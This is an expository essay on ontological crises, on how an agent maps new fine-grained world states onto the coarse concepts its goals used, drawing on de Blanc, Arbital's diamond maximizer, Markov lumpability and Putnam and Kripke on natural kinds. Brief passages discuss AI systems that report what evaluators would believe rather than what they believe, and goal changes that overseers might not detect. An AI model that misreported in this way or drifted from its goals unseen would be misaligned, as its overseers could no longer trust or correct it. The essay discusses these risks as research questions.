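# Non-unique coarse-grainings: which fine-grained states count as the things an agent valued?

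## What is a coarse-graining, and why is there usually more than one?

A coarse-graining is a description of a system that sorts its detailed states into groups and treats all the states in a group as one. Physicists coarse-grain when they describe a gas by its pressure and volume and ignore where each molecule is. Statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, depends on coarse-graining, and so do parts of the study of causation, the philosophy of mind and research on neural networks.

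Suppose an agent, meaning anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, describes its goal in coarse terms and then comes to believe a more detailed account of the world. To keep pursuing the goal, it has to decide which of the detailed states count as what it wanted. Usually several groupings of those states fit everything it knew before, and the choice between them can change what it does.

### The basic terms

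An agent's *world model*, or *ontology*, is the set of states, objects and laws it uses to describe its environment. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and can step left or right. When two models describe the same environment at different levels of detail, a state of the finer model is a *microstate* and a state of the coarser one is a *macrostate*. For example, a microstate of a gas lists the position and velocity of every molecule, while "two litres at one atmosphere" is a macrostate that matches an enormous number of microstates.

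A *partition* puts every microstate in exactly one block, with one block for each macrostate. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) uses a toy weather model with the states sun, rain and snow as an example. Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" gives a partition with two blocks, {sun} and {rain, snow}.

The *coarse-graining map*, φ, is the function that assigns each state in the fine model to a state in the coarse one. For example, φ(rain) = φ(snow) = bad. Because φ sends many fine states to one coarse state, you can't tell from "bad" whether it is raining or snowing. A map contains slightly more information than a partition because it also names the blocks.

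A utility function U gives each state a number for how much the agent wants it. If U covers only the old macrostates, the agent can still score a microstate s by finding its macrostate φ(s) and looking up the value, U(φ(s)), which is called the *translated utility*. If sun is worth 1 and bad weather 0, then snow is worth 0 because φ maps it to bad weather. de Blanc proposed this composition as a way out of an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent's goal is undefined in the model it now believes. (de Blanc's φ is a little more general because it can return a probability distribution over old states.) The formula is trivial to apply once the agent has φ, so all the difficulty is in finding φ.

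A *causal model* is a set of variables with an equation for each. An *intervention* sets one or more variables to chosen values and overrides their equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model can be used to predict the effects of interventions as well as which variables go together. For example, suppose air pressure drives both a barometer's needle and the chance of a storm. Pushing the needle to "fair" is an intervention on the needle, and it doesn't change the chance of a storm. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) treats an agent's actions as interventions and the agent's utility as a variable in the model. Coarse-graining a causal model therefore takes more than grouping states. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) links the two levels by a map on variables and a relation between the interventions at each level.

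### How many candidates there are

Mathematicians call the number of partitions of n states the nth Bell number. *Set Partitions*, a reference page from the US standards agency NIST, lists 15 partitions for four states, 115,975 for ten, and about 5.8 trillion for nineteen.

Of the 15 partitions of four states, one lumps all the states together, one keeps them all apart, six have three blocks and seven have two. There are 16 ways to give each state one of two labels. Two of these use only one label, and the other 14 form pairs that differ only by swapping the labels, which leaves seven two-block partitions. Michigan State University's *Set Partitions* lists all seven. For infinitely many microstates, *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) proves that no list of finitely describable distinctions is enough to build every partition if each partition can use only finitely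 many entries from the list.

These counts exaggerate the problem in one respect, because most partitions are useless. Nobody would treat an arbitrary set of molecular arrangements as a kind of weather. Palessandro distinguishes the partitions that exist from those that are admissible for a given problem. A partition might be admissible because it matches what instruments can measure, is sufficient for some prediction, or captures a difference in function. But the criterion for admissibility needs some basis, and more than one partition may still meet it. Palessandro's simplest example is a space of two bits, where each bit splits the four states differently and both are sensible variables.

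### A switch with two bits

Suppose an agent's old model contains a switch with two states, on and off, and an action *a* that flips it. The agent values "on", so U(on) = 1 and U(off) = 0. Then the agent learns that the switch is a pair of bits (x, y) and that *a* flips both of them. Only two of the four microstates have ever occurred, (1,1), which the agent took for on, and (0,0), which it took for off. The agent now has to decide how the coarse-graining φ should classify (1,0) and (0,1).

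There are 16 functions from four microstates to {on, off}. Experience fixes φ(1,1) = on and φ(0,0) = off but not the values for the other two microstates, so four functions remain. "On" could mean that x = 1, that y = 1, that both are 1, or that at least one is. (Of the seven ways to partition the microstates into two blocks, these are the four that separate (1,1) from (0,0).) The switch's history gives no reason to prefer any of the four, since they agree on every state it has ever been in.

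As long as the agent can only take action *a*, the disagreement makes no difference, because *a* only leads from (1,1) to (0,0) and back. Now suppose a second action, *b*, becomes available, which flips only x. It leads from (1,1) to (0,1) and from (0,0) to (1,0).

| "On" means | (1,0) is | (0,1) is | *b* from (1,1) | *b* from (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | on | off | on → off | off → on |
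| y = 1 | off | on | stays on | stays off |
| both | off | off | on → off | stays off |
| at least one | on | on | stays on | off → on |

With the switch at (1,1), *b* destroys the valued state under two of the maps and keeps it under the other two. The last two columns together show what *b* does from either familiar state. If "on" means x = 1, *b* is a second toggle, and if it means y = 1, *b* has no effect on whether the switch is on. If "on" means both, *b* always leaves the switch off, and if it means at least one, *b* always leaves it on. The old model did not include *b*, so the agent has no earlier belief about *b* to rely on.

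An agent that starts at (0,0) can press *a* and reach "on" under every map. The choice of φ matters when *a* breaks, when *b* takes less effort, or when *b* would bring some other benefit and the agent wants to know what it would give up by pressing it.

The number of maps that fit the past grows quickly with the number of microstates that have not occurred. If the fine model has n microstates and k of them have occurred, then 2^(n−k) ways of sorting them into on and off fit the past. Three bits that have always moved together leave 64 maps, and ten such bits leave 2^1022. A stricter requirement, that φ get the effects of interventions right, might reduce the number.

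### Where the surplus maps come from

In the switch example, more than one map fits because some of the states had never occurred before. The agent had needed its concept of "on" only for the states that had occurred, and all four maps fit those equally well.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a similar result about AI systems trained to answer questions. If the training feedback is always correct, two kinds of system can get full marks: an honest one that reports what it believes, and one that reports what human evaluators would judge to be true. The two differ only where the evaluators would be wrong, and by assumption the training contained no such cases. The theorem is that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest system.

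The switch closely resembles the case of "x = 1" and "y = 1", except that Friedl and colleagues know which of the two systems they want and have difficulty getting it. With the switch, it is not obvious that there is any fact about which map the agent wanted. More evidence may not help. When (1,0) turns up, the agent will learn that it can occur and how it behaves, but will still have to decide whether it is "on".

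Two agents can also learn to make the same predictions with models that contain different latent variables, which are hidden quantities that explain the observations. Matching predictions alone do not guarantee that one agent's latents are functions of the other's, but *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that do.

There can also be more than one map when every state is familiar, because several partitions of the same microstates can each obey their own laws. Different sets of measurements sometimes yield the same partition. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, as Shalizi and Moore explain in *What Is a Macrostate?*, measuring pressure and volume yields the same partition as measuring temperature and entropy, so the two descriptions differ only in vocabulary. Other sets of measurements yield partitions that are finer, coarser, or incomparable, meaning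 that neither is a subdivision of the other. For example, thermodynamics describes a fluid by totals and averages for the whole system, while hydrodynamics describes it by local densities. Many hydrodynamic macrostates correspond to one thermodynamic macrostate, and both theories have passed their tests for many systems. Shalizi and Moore argue that if macrostates were purely objective, physicists would have to use a single level of description, but they use several.

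A Markov chain is a system that jumps between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A partition of the states is *lumpable* if all the states within a block have the same chance of jumping into any given block. The blocks then form a smaller Markov chain. Rain and snow can be merged, for example, because the chance of sun tomorrow is the same after either, but many other mergers fail this test. D'Angeli and Donno (2013), in *The lumpability property for a family of Markov chains*, point out that one chain can have many lumpings that are not refinements of one another.

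D'Angeli and Donno's first example is a Markov chain on four states, which can be written as pairs of bits. The chain moves with probability 5/12 to each of the two states that share its current first bit (including its current state) and with probability 1/12 to each of the other two. They lump the states by the second bit, which is then a fair coin flip at every step. Lumping by the first bit also works, and that bit keeps its value with probability 5/6. So does lumping by whether the two bits are equal, which gives another fair coin flip. Three of the seven two-block partitions are therefore lumpable, and none of the three subdivides another. The first bit is arguably the most interesting variable, since its next value depends on its current one and the other two variables are noise. Still, an agent that valued "the second bit is 1" would not be mistaken about any law.

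A goal can also be too vague to fix a boundary. Suppose an agent wants its room warm, and its old model has just two states, warm and cold. It then gets a thermometer that reads to a hundredth of a degree. The agent has experienced every temperature on the thermometer many times, and none of them marks a physical change in the room. Its goal may still not determine whether 18.60 degrees counts as warm, in which case more readings won't settle it.

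Physicists have a similar freedom, though it usually causes them little trouble. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) defines macrostates by rounding a few measured quantities to a limited resolution, and acknowledges that different physicists may choose different quantities and rounding scales. An agent that wants diamonds, and discovers that carbon atoms have parts and come in several isotopes, could easily face both vagueness and states it has not encountered before.

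A good reason to coarse-grain can leave open which partition to use. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) considers two standard defences of coarse-graining in physics, that observers have limited precision and that the microscopic and macroscopic scales really are separate. It argues that even if both succeeded, they would not determine the right partition. The agent with the switch likewise needs some φ, because without one its goal doesn't apply to the world it now believes in, but so far it has no grounds for choosing any particular one of the four. Grounds might come from the meaning of its old word "on", the laws that the coarse states obey, the effects of its actions, how much the coarse states reveal about causes, or whatever it wanted the switch for. If none of these is enough, the agent can pick a map arbitrarily, hedge across all four,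 or accept that its goal never covered (1,0).

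## How does the choice of map change what an agent pursues?

The agent with the two-bit switch still has no way to choose among its four maps. De Blanc proposed a procedure and tried it on a small example. The procedure preserves some goals exactly and turns others into compromises that the agent may have no reason to want.

### Choosing the map by prediction

The procedure works on *finite state models*, which have a fixed list of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading with a probability that depends on the current state. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. A single sensor matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state.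 With n states and s possible readings, Tˣ is n × n and A is s × n. Each column is a probability distribution. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

de Blanc puts two maps between the models. One is φ, and the other, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹, runs back from the old model to the new, though it need not be a true inverse. Both are stochastic: their outputs are probability distributions over states. They should depend only on the structure of the two models and ignore how anyone has labelled the states. If the two models are nearly the same apart from their labels, the maps should come close to a plain relabelling.

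The procedure tests a pair of maps by using each model to simulate the other. It takes a state of the new model, translates it into the old model with φ, applies an action there, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to the new model's prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should approximate T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction. The maps should also approximately preserve sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

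de Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when p and q agree, and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. Adding it up over the columns of each pair of matrices, written D, gives the total to minimise:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

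(de Blanc's printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms, but those matrices don't have matching dimensions, so nobody could multiply them. The version above follows de Blanc's text.)

This total does not include the agent's utility function U. The procedure first finds the φ that best lets the two models predict each other, then applies U.

In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader asked why de Blanc chose this measure, which gives a different result when p and q are swapped. The total treats each model as the truth once, so swapping the old and new models doesn't change it. But a measure that penalised ruling things out less could favour different maps, and de Blanc gives no argument for this one. Another reader thought it was premature to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical questions about changing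 ontologies were open. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

### Four cells become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and stepping into a wall leaves it where it is. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still stand at the right end, but allows that it might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it expected, though this stretches plausibility a bit.

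de Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by hill-climbing, which means making small changes that lower the total. It found several local optima, or pairs of maps that no small change improves. In the best pair from ten runs, φ sends new cells 1 and 2 to old cells 1 and 2, and new cells 4 and 5 to old cells 3 and 4. It splits the new middle cell, giving a weight of 0.503 to old cell 2 and 0.496 to old cell 3.

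φ splits the middle cell between old cells 2 and 3 because neither matches how it behaves. A step left from the middle cell leads to new cell 2, and a step right leads to new cell 4. If φ put it wholly in old cell 2, a step left in the old model would wrongly lead to the left end, and if φ put it wholly in old cell 3, a step right would wrongly lead to the right end. With the split, the old model gives some probability to the correct result of each step.

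The margin is fairly narrow. Splitting the middle cell evenly between old cells 2 and 3 gives a total of about 6.8 at best. Putting it wholly in either one gives about 7.3 at best, and the result is the same for both because the corridor is its own mirror image. These totals were worked out by hand with natural logarithms, keeping the other four cells where de Blanc's program put them.

For any old goal, the value of a new cell is the average of the old values, weighted by φ:

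| Old goal (worth 1) | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end (old cell 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

The goal that de Blanc tested carries over unchanged. The right end is easy to match between the two models because the agent can see it and, in both models, stepping right from it leaves the agent in place. A goal of standing anywhere between the ends also carries over, apart from rounding, because both halves of the split cell have the same value.

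An agent that wanted to stand in old cell 3 does worse. It will head for new cell 4, but it will settle for the middle cell if something blocks the way or the penalty for the last step is more than about half the goal's value. If an all-or-nothing map had given the middle cell a value of 1, the agent would have been content to stop there regardless, and if the map had given it 0, the agent would have gained nothing by stopping there.

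de Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That is a generous description of the middle cell. By de Blanc's own matrix, a round trip from the middle cell returns to it only 28 per cent of the time and ends in each neighbouring cell about 36 per cent of the time. The old model has no state for the middle cell, so the translation loses most of what distinguishes it.

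The local optima are a further worry because an agent that ran this procedure on itself could end up with a different goal depending on where its search started. De Blanc reports only the best result, so it is hard to tell how much the others would have changed the goal.

### Is an average an answer?

The 0.496 measures how useful old cell 3 is as a stand-in when predicting what the new middle cell does. It is not the probability that the agent is in old cell 3, because the agent knows it is in the middle cell and no further observation could show otherwise. Using the number to average utilities treats a gap in the agent's goal as if it were risk. For example, the agent would be indifferent between standing in the middle cell for certain and taking a 49.6 per cent chance of standing in new cell 4.

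Partial credit might still be reasonable for some goals. If the agent wanted to be close to something in old cell 3, about half credit for the cell next door could be roughly right. If it wanted to stand on the one square that opens a door, the middle cell either is that square or isn't, and 0.496 is wrong in both cases. The transition and sensor matrices don't record which kind of goal the agent had. (Averaging over the four maps for the two-bit switch has the same defect: it makes (1,0) and (0,1) worth one half each.)

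Composing U with φ can also go wrong when nobody disputes φ. Suppose an agent lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and values each position at its number, so it wants to reach the far end. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99, ten inside each old one. The obvious φ divides by ten and rounds down, which gives all ten positions inside an old one the same utility. Positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, so the agent will stop at 90, nine steps short of the end, although most people would say that it still wants to get there.

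The agent could smooth the staircase instead. It would start with a prior that ranks utility functions by plausibility, then choose the most plausible one whose average over each block of ten matches that block's old value. A prior that favours smooth functions would select (x − 4.5)/10, a straight line that makes position 99 worth 9.45 and gives the agent a reason to take every step.

The whole difficulty is then in choosing the prior. It might favour functions that give similar values to states one action apart, respect the symmetries of the environment, or can be computed by a short program. These criteria can conflict, and the first is plainly wrong for some goals, such as staying on the right side of a border. Calling these preferences over functions a prior doesn't explain where they come from, and someone has to give them to the agent.

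Instead of smoothing, one could use a stochastic φ, which need not jump at the edge of a block. It could send position 37 to old position 3 with weight 0.75 and to old position 4 with weight 0.25, giving 3.25, the same value as the straight line. So the staircase doesn't rule out de Blanc's approach. But a weighted average of old values can't exceed the highest of them, so no newly discovered state could be worth more than 9. It is also unclear whether de Blanc's procedure would find a gradual map, because one step in the old model corresponds to ten in the new one, and de Blanc leaves models with different time steps for later work.

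The rule that the new values must average out to the old one has a counterpart in decision theory. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) models an agent that comes to distinguish two ways of carrying out what it had treated as a single option. The paper's *refinement reflection principle* requires the option's present value to equal the value the agent expects it to have after the refinement. If the two versions turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂, and the first has probability q, then the present value is the expectation of q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂. An agent that expects the refinement to raise the option's value should already value the option more.

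The principle fixes the average value of an option's finer versions, but not how value is split among them. An option worth 1 might divide into two equally likely versions worth 1 and 1, or 2 and 0. The split matters because the agent can pick the version it prefers. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange. Each sees only "divide it" or "fight over it" until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain from refining its values before it acts.

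A deterministic φ rules out any such gain, because U(φ(s)) gives every microstate in a block the same value. An arborist who translated values that way would value getting the seeds and getting the rind equally. Preserving an old goal exactly has this drawback even when the map is right.

### The diamond maximizer

*Diamond maximizer* is an article on Arbital, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started. It poses the problem of specifying a program that would make about as much diamond as physics allows, given practically unlimited computing power. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms that each bond to exactly four other carbon atoms, so the problem avoids the difficulty of describing complicated human values. The article still describes the problem as extremely hard, partly because the agent may change its mind about what carbon is.

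Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through a deliberately unrealistic example. An agent called AIXI-atomic can only consider universes made of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. Its model represents carbon atoms as objects of type 6, and its utility function counts the type-6 objects that bond to exactly four others. In the real universe atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the experiments is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer. The article doesn't try to predict what this would look like in the real universe.

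AIXI-atomic never faces a choice of φ, because it can't adopt the new model. Yet it acts as though it had adopted quantum physics and decided that no arrangement of quarks could be a diamond. According to Arbital, giving all universes of quarks zero probability produces the same behaviour as giving them all the same utility.

A sensible agent would *rebind* its goal. It would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and that a bond is really a sharing of electrons, and it would count those instead. It might not have to search for this map as de Blanc's program did, since a new theory usually comes with an account of how it relates to the old one. For example, special relativity came with a rule for combining velocities that gives almost the Newtonian answer at low speeds. Arbital says that there are no candidate formulas for rebinding, but this overlooks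 de Blanc's. However, his formula would be hopeless for anything the size of chemistry.

The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) says that in the usual examples, it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Rebinding "carbon" to nuclei with six protons is similarly obvious, but how to treat isotopes is less so. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, while carbon-14 nuclei have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds but weighs more. The agent's old model had no neutrons, so its goal contained nothing about them, and both "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" fit its old use of "carbon". Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* stipulates that any number of neutrons is allowed. The *Ontology identification problem* page leaves the question open because, it says, nobody can guess what considerations the agent would bring to it.

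The choice affects ordinary diamonds too. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. If only carbon-12 counts, an atom in a diamond contributes only when it and all four of its neighbours are carbon-12, which is true of about 95 per cent of atoms (0.989 to the fifth power). An agent with the stricter map would have some reason to take apart natural diamonds and rebuild them from purified carbon, while an agent with the looser map would leave them alone. The two agents would have behaved identically until they learned to tell isotopes apart.

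Small differences of this kind may be hard for an observer to catch. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reproduces researcher Stuart Armstrong's ranking, by danger, of what an ontological crisis might do to an AI's goals. Armstrong considers the danger low if the goals become so scrambled that the AI can't influence whether it achieves them. He considers it greatest if the new goals are the old ones with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to detect the change. The ranking is informal, but the same difficulty arises with maps that agree on every familiar case, since watching the agent in familiar surroundings wouldn't show which map it had adopted.

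One commenter on the *Ontology identification problem* page argues that the difficulty is an artefact of the example, because nobody would build a capable AI by writing out what diamond is in a fixed model of the world. On this view, the AI would learn the concept from experience, and the same learning process could find diamonds again under the new physics. This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic, and it may well deal with the step from atoms to nuclei. It doesn't help much with carbon-14, because if none of the examples the AI learned from distinguished the isotopes, repeating the process would add no information about whether carbon-14 counts.

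Arbital recommends that in ambiguous cases the AI ask its programmers rather than optimise a weighted mixture of the candidates, especially when the candidates call for different strategies. De Blanc's averages are roughly such a mixture. But the AI's concept of a programmer may need rebinding too. If it thinks of programmers as things made of carbon atoms and now finds only quantum fields, it must first decide whom to ask.

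The AI would also have to ask about the right cases. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. The person sees only some observations, forms beliefs about which features are present, and gives feedback. Lang and Forré show how much this feedback leaves undetermined, even if we know exactly how the person forms those beliefs. In particular, they prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs across all the observations span the combinations of features that can occur.

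Suppose a person has only judged stones that are both hard and sparkling, and gives them a value of 1. The two features are worth 1 together, but hardness might account for all of that value or none of it, so the value of a hard, dull stone is unknown. Asking the person about a hard, dull stone would settle it, if they have an answer. Lang and Forré assume that there is a true set of values to infer. But someone who has never thought about isotopes may not have a view on carbon-14 for the AI to find.

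Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. People are used to caring about whole human minds, and then learn that minds have parts, some of which other animals share. Chimpanzees can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Even if these facts were beyond dispute, people would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would settle that question, perhaps without anyone noticing. On this view, choosing a map is partly a value judgement.

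The comparison is inexact because people knew about chimpanzees long before they knew about neurons, and already had opinions about how to treat them, whereas the diamond maximizer had no opinion about isotopes. But the chimpanzee does show that one borderline case can involve many considerations, since people argue about suffering, intelligence, kinship and language. A measure of predictive fit like de Blanc's probably wouldn't capture all of these.

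### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if something you value, X, turns out to consist of Y, you should by default value Y as you valued X, unless you have some reason not to. Suppose someone values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this default, the moving particles are the heat they cared about, so a warm summer is still better than a cold winter. Without it, they might conclude that there is no such thing as heat and that nothing they cared about exists.

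Consistency alone doesn't force anyone to accept this. An agent that stops caring about warmth is coherent, and so is one that cares about particle motion, and neither wants to become the other. Arbital appeals to people who haven't made up their minds, arguing that it doesn't seem sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. The appeal is persuasive, if only because hardly anything people care about is fundamental in physics. Pärnpuu counts the molecular theory of heat among the simpler cases, because a *bridge law*, which connects a term of one theory with a term of the other, links heat to particle motion.

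People can also choose which version of their goal to translate. Suppose they once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that caloric was what they valued. When physicists discard caloric, they could look for whatever is most like it, perhaps electricity, but that would be strange to value for the sake of warmth. Arbital suggests that they return to the feeling about warmth they had before they adopted the theory, and find out what that feeling responds to. An agent like de Blanc's may not be able to do this, because its utility function is defined on the states of its old model. Unless its designers gave it something more basic, it has no earlier goal to return to.

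The default is hard to apply when X turns out to be two things. Arbital's example is someone who had always thought of the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers as one valuable warmth. Perhaps both physical kinds of warmth keep their value, or perhaps learning how different they are changes how the person feels about one of them. Learning more physics won't settle which is right. The valuable thing might also be the activation of a nerve receptor that responds to both high temperatures and capsaicin, the compound that makes chilis hot.

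The three readings lead to different behaviour. An agent that values only particle motion will light fires. One that values both kinds of heat will grow chilis if that takes fewer resources. One that values the activation of the receptor may need neither, since it could stimulate the nerve directly. All three follow the rule that Y inherits the value of X, but they disagree about what Y is.

It might help to ask, as Arbital suggests, what you would have come to value if you had grown up knowing the facts. Someone who had always known that heat is particle motion would probably enjoy a warm room just as much. The answer is much less clear for chilis and fireplaces. Someone who had always known the difference between them might have valued the shared sensation, or might never have used one word for both.

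## Does the meaning of an old word settle what it covers?

The agent's old word for the thing it valued may already have covered some microstates and excluded others before the agent knew about microstates. If so, the agent doesn't have to choose a map. It could find the right φ by working out what the word had referred to all along, and the other maps would be mistakes. Many philosophers think words like "water" and "gold" work this way.

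### Samples and sameness

The *extension* of a word is the set of things it is true of. On an older view, speakers associate each word with a description, and the extension is whatever fits that description. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, attacked this view with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is XYZ instead of H₂O. "XYZ" is Putnam's abbreviation for a long and complicated chemical formula. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people of Twin Earth call it "water". Putnam holds that visitors from Earth would at first take it for water, but correct themselves after analysing it.

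Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when neither planet had the chemistry to tell the liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about what each called "water". Yet on Putnam's account, the first man's word already referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If the first man had travelled to Twin Earth and called its lakes water, he would have been wrong, though chemists could not have shown this for about another fifty years.

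Putnam explains how someone who had never heard of hydrogen could have used the word "water" to refer to H₂O. In his example, a speaker points at a glass and says "this liquid is water". The speaker means that anything is water if it is the *same liquid* as the stuff in the glass, provided that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what people in the speaker's community call water. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer.

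Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) gives a similar account of the word "gold". Kripke imagines someone introducing it as a name for the substance found in certain items, or at least in "almost all of them". This allows for a few of the items being iron pyrites, or fool's gold, which scientists can later exclude. People who have never seen gold learn the word from others and use it to refer to the same substance. Kripke thinks biologists who deny that whales are fish are correcting ordinary speakers without changing what "fish" means. According to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), arguments like Putnam's and Kripke's led many philosophers to abandon the description view.

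Putnam argues that we can say Archimedes was wrong about a piece of metal that passed every test for gold in his day, because we have a better theory than he did. He adds that Archimedes would have come to agree. The metal might have separated into two when it melted, for example, and Archimedes could have seen, without learning any modern chemistry, that it behaved unlike the rest of his gold.

If this is right, an agent that valued water can easily resolve its ontological crisis. It should count a microstate as containing water when the stuff in it is the same liquid as the old samples. The agent can use chemistry to find out which microstates those are, so it doesn't have to decide what the word covers.

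The method works less well for the two-bit switch. All the agent's samples of "on" were (1,1) and all its samples of "off" were (0,0). If "the same state" means the same in both bits, then (1,0) is neither on nor off, but each of the four maps has to label it one or the other. If it means the same in the bit that matters, the agent has to know which bit that is, and it can't learn this from its samples because the two bits were always equal.

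### The same in what respect?

A nugget of gold is also a piece of metal, a chemical element and something yellow, so pointing at it doesn't fix which of these kinds the speaker is naming. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny support a causal account of reference but add a descriptive requirement, that the speaker must have in mind roughly what sort of kind the word is for. This rules out "metal" and "yellow thing", but it can't separate two kinds whose difference the speaker had no way to think about, and a finer model tends to introduce kinds like these.

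The argument from Twin Earth to H₂O also needs a premise that the story doesn't supply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher Nathan Salmon examined Keith Donnellan's reconstruction of the argument, which has three steps: water is whatever is the same substance as this sample; this sample has the structure H₂O; and being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. The last step, which makes up most of the agent's φ, is a substantive claim about substances that doesn't follow from any theory of how words refer.

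Putnam writes that two liquids are the same if they agree in their important physical properties, and that importance depends on the speaker's interests. Normally a liquid's composition is what matters. But "water" can mean chemically pure water in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another, and someone using XYZ as water may sometimes call it water. Putnam says that context even determines whether tiger-like animals on Mars with a silicon chemistry are tigers.

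These concessions are easy to miss because people tend to speak of a single Kripke–Putnam theory. Hacking argues in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* that the two ended up with very different theories. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues against Putnam that if importance varies with interests, he has to replace the single relation of being the same substance with several, each relative to a theory. W. V. Quine expected something like this anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that each science, as it matures, replaces the general notion of similarity with its own. Zoologists, for instance, can ask how recently two animals had a common ancestor.

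Kripke says less about interests, but he grants that if "same kind" is vague, then so was the original notion of gold. He adds that this ordinarily makes no difference in practice. That is true of gold rings, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can rearrange matter and will look for whatever is easiest to make that still counts as what it values.

Heavy water is a real example of the vagueness. Its hydrogen is deuterium, an isotope whose nucleus has a neutron as well as the single proton of ordinary hydrogen. It is clear, and harmless in small amounts, but it is about 11 per cent denser than ordinary water, it freezes at nearly 4 degrees Celsius, and its ice sinks in tap water. Rats that drink nothing else die once it makes up about half of the water in their bodies.

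Is it the same liquid as the stuff in the lake? It is if two liquids are the same whenever their atoms belong to the same elements in the same arrangement, and it isn't if neutrons count. Chemists call it heavy *water*, but that proves little, since people also say "fool's gold". The old samples don't help much either. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 on Earth is deuterium, so there was some in every glass that anyone ever pointed at, but Kripke's "almost all" lets a speaker treat a small part of the sample as an impurity. (The same goes for carbon-14 and the diamond maximizer.)

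Suppose explorers who knew nothing about deuterium had found heavy water filling the seas of another planet, as Putnam's visitors found XYZ. They would have seen that its ice sank in ordinary water and that rats died from drinking it. If they had reported that the planet had no water, only a similar but poisonous liquid, it is hard to see what fact about the word "water" they would have got wrong. In fact, chemists discovered deuterium in ordinary hydrogen in 1931, so it was natural to describe heavy water as a variety of water.

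The philosophical article *Water is not H2O* identifies the general assumption here, which is that the kinds ordinary speakers recognise correspond to kinds in science. Without that assumption, nobody could discover in a laboratory what an everyday word covers. Even if "water" does correspond to some chemical kind, one candidate includes heavy water and another doesn't.

### Jade

Putnam notes that the word "jade" turned out to cover two minerals with different structures. Nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, while jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, but both have the same unusual texture. He says that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, it would likewise have been correct to say that there were two kinds of water.

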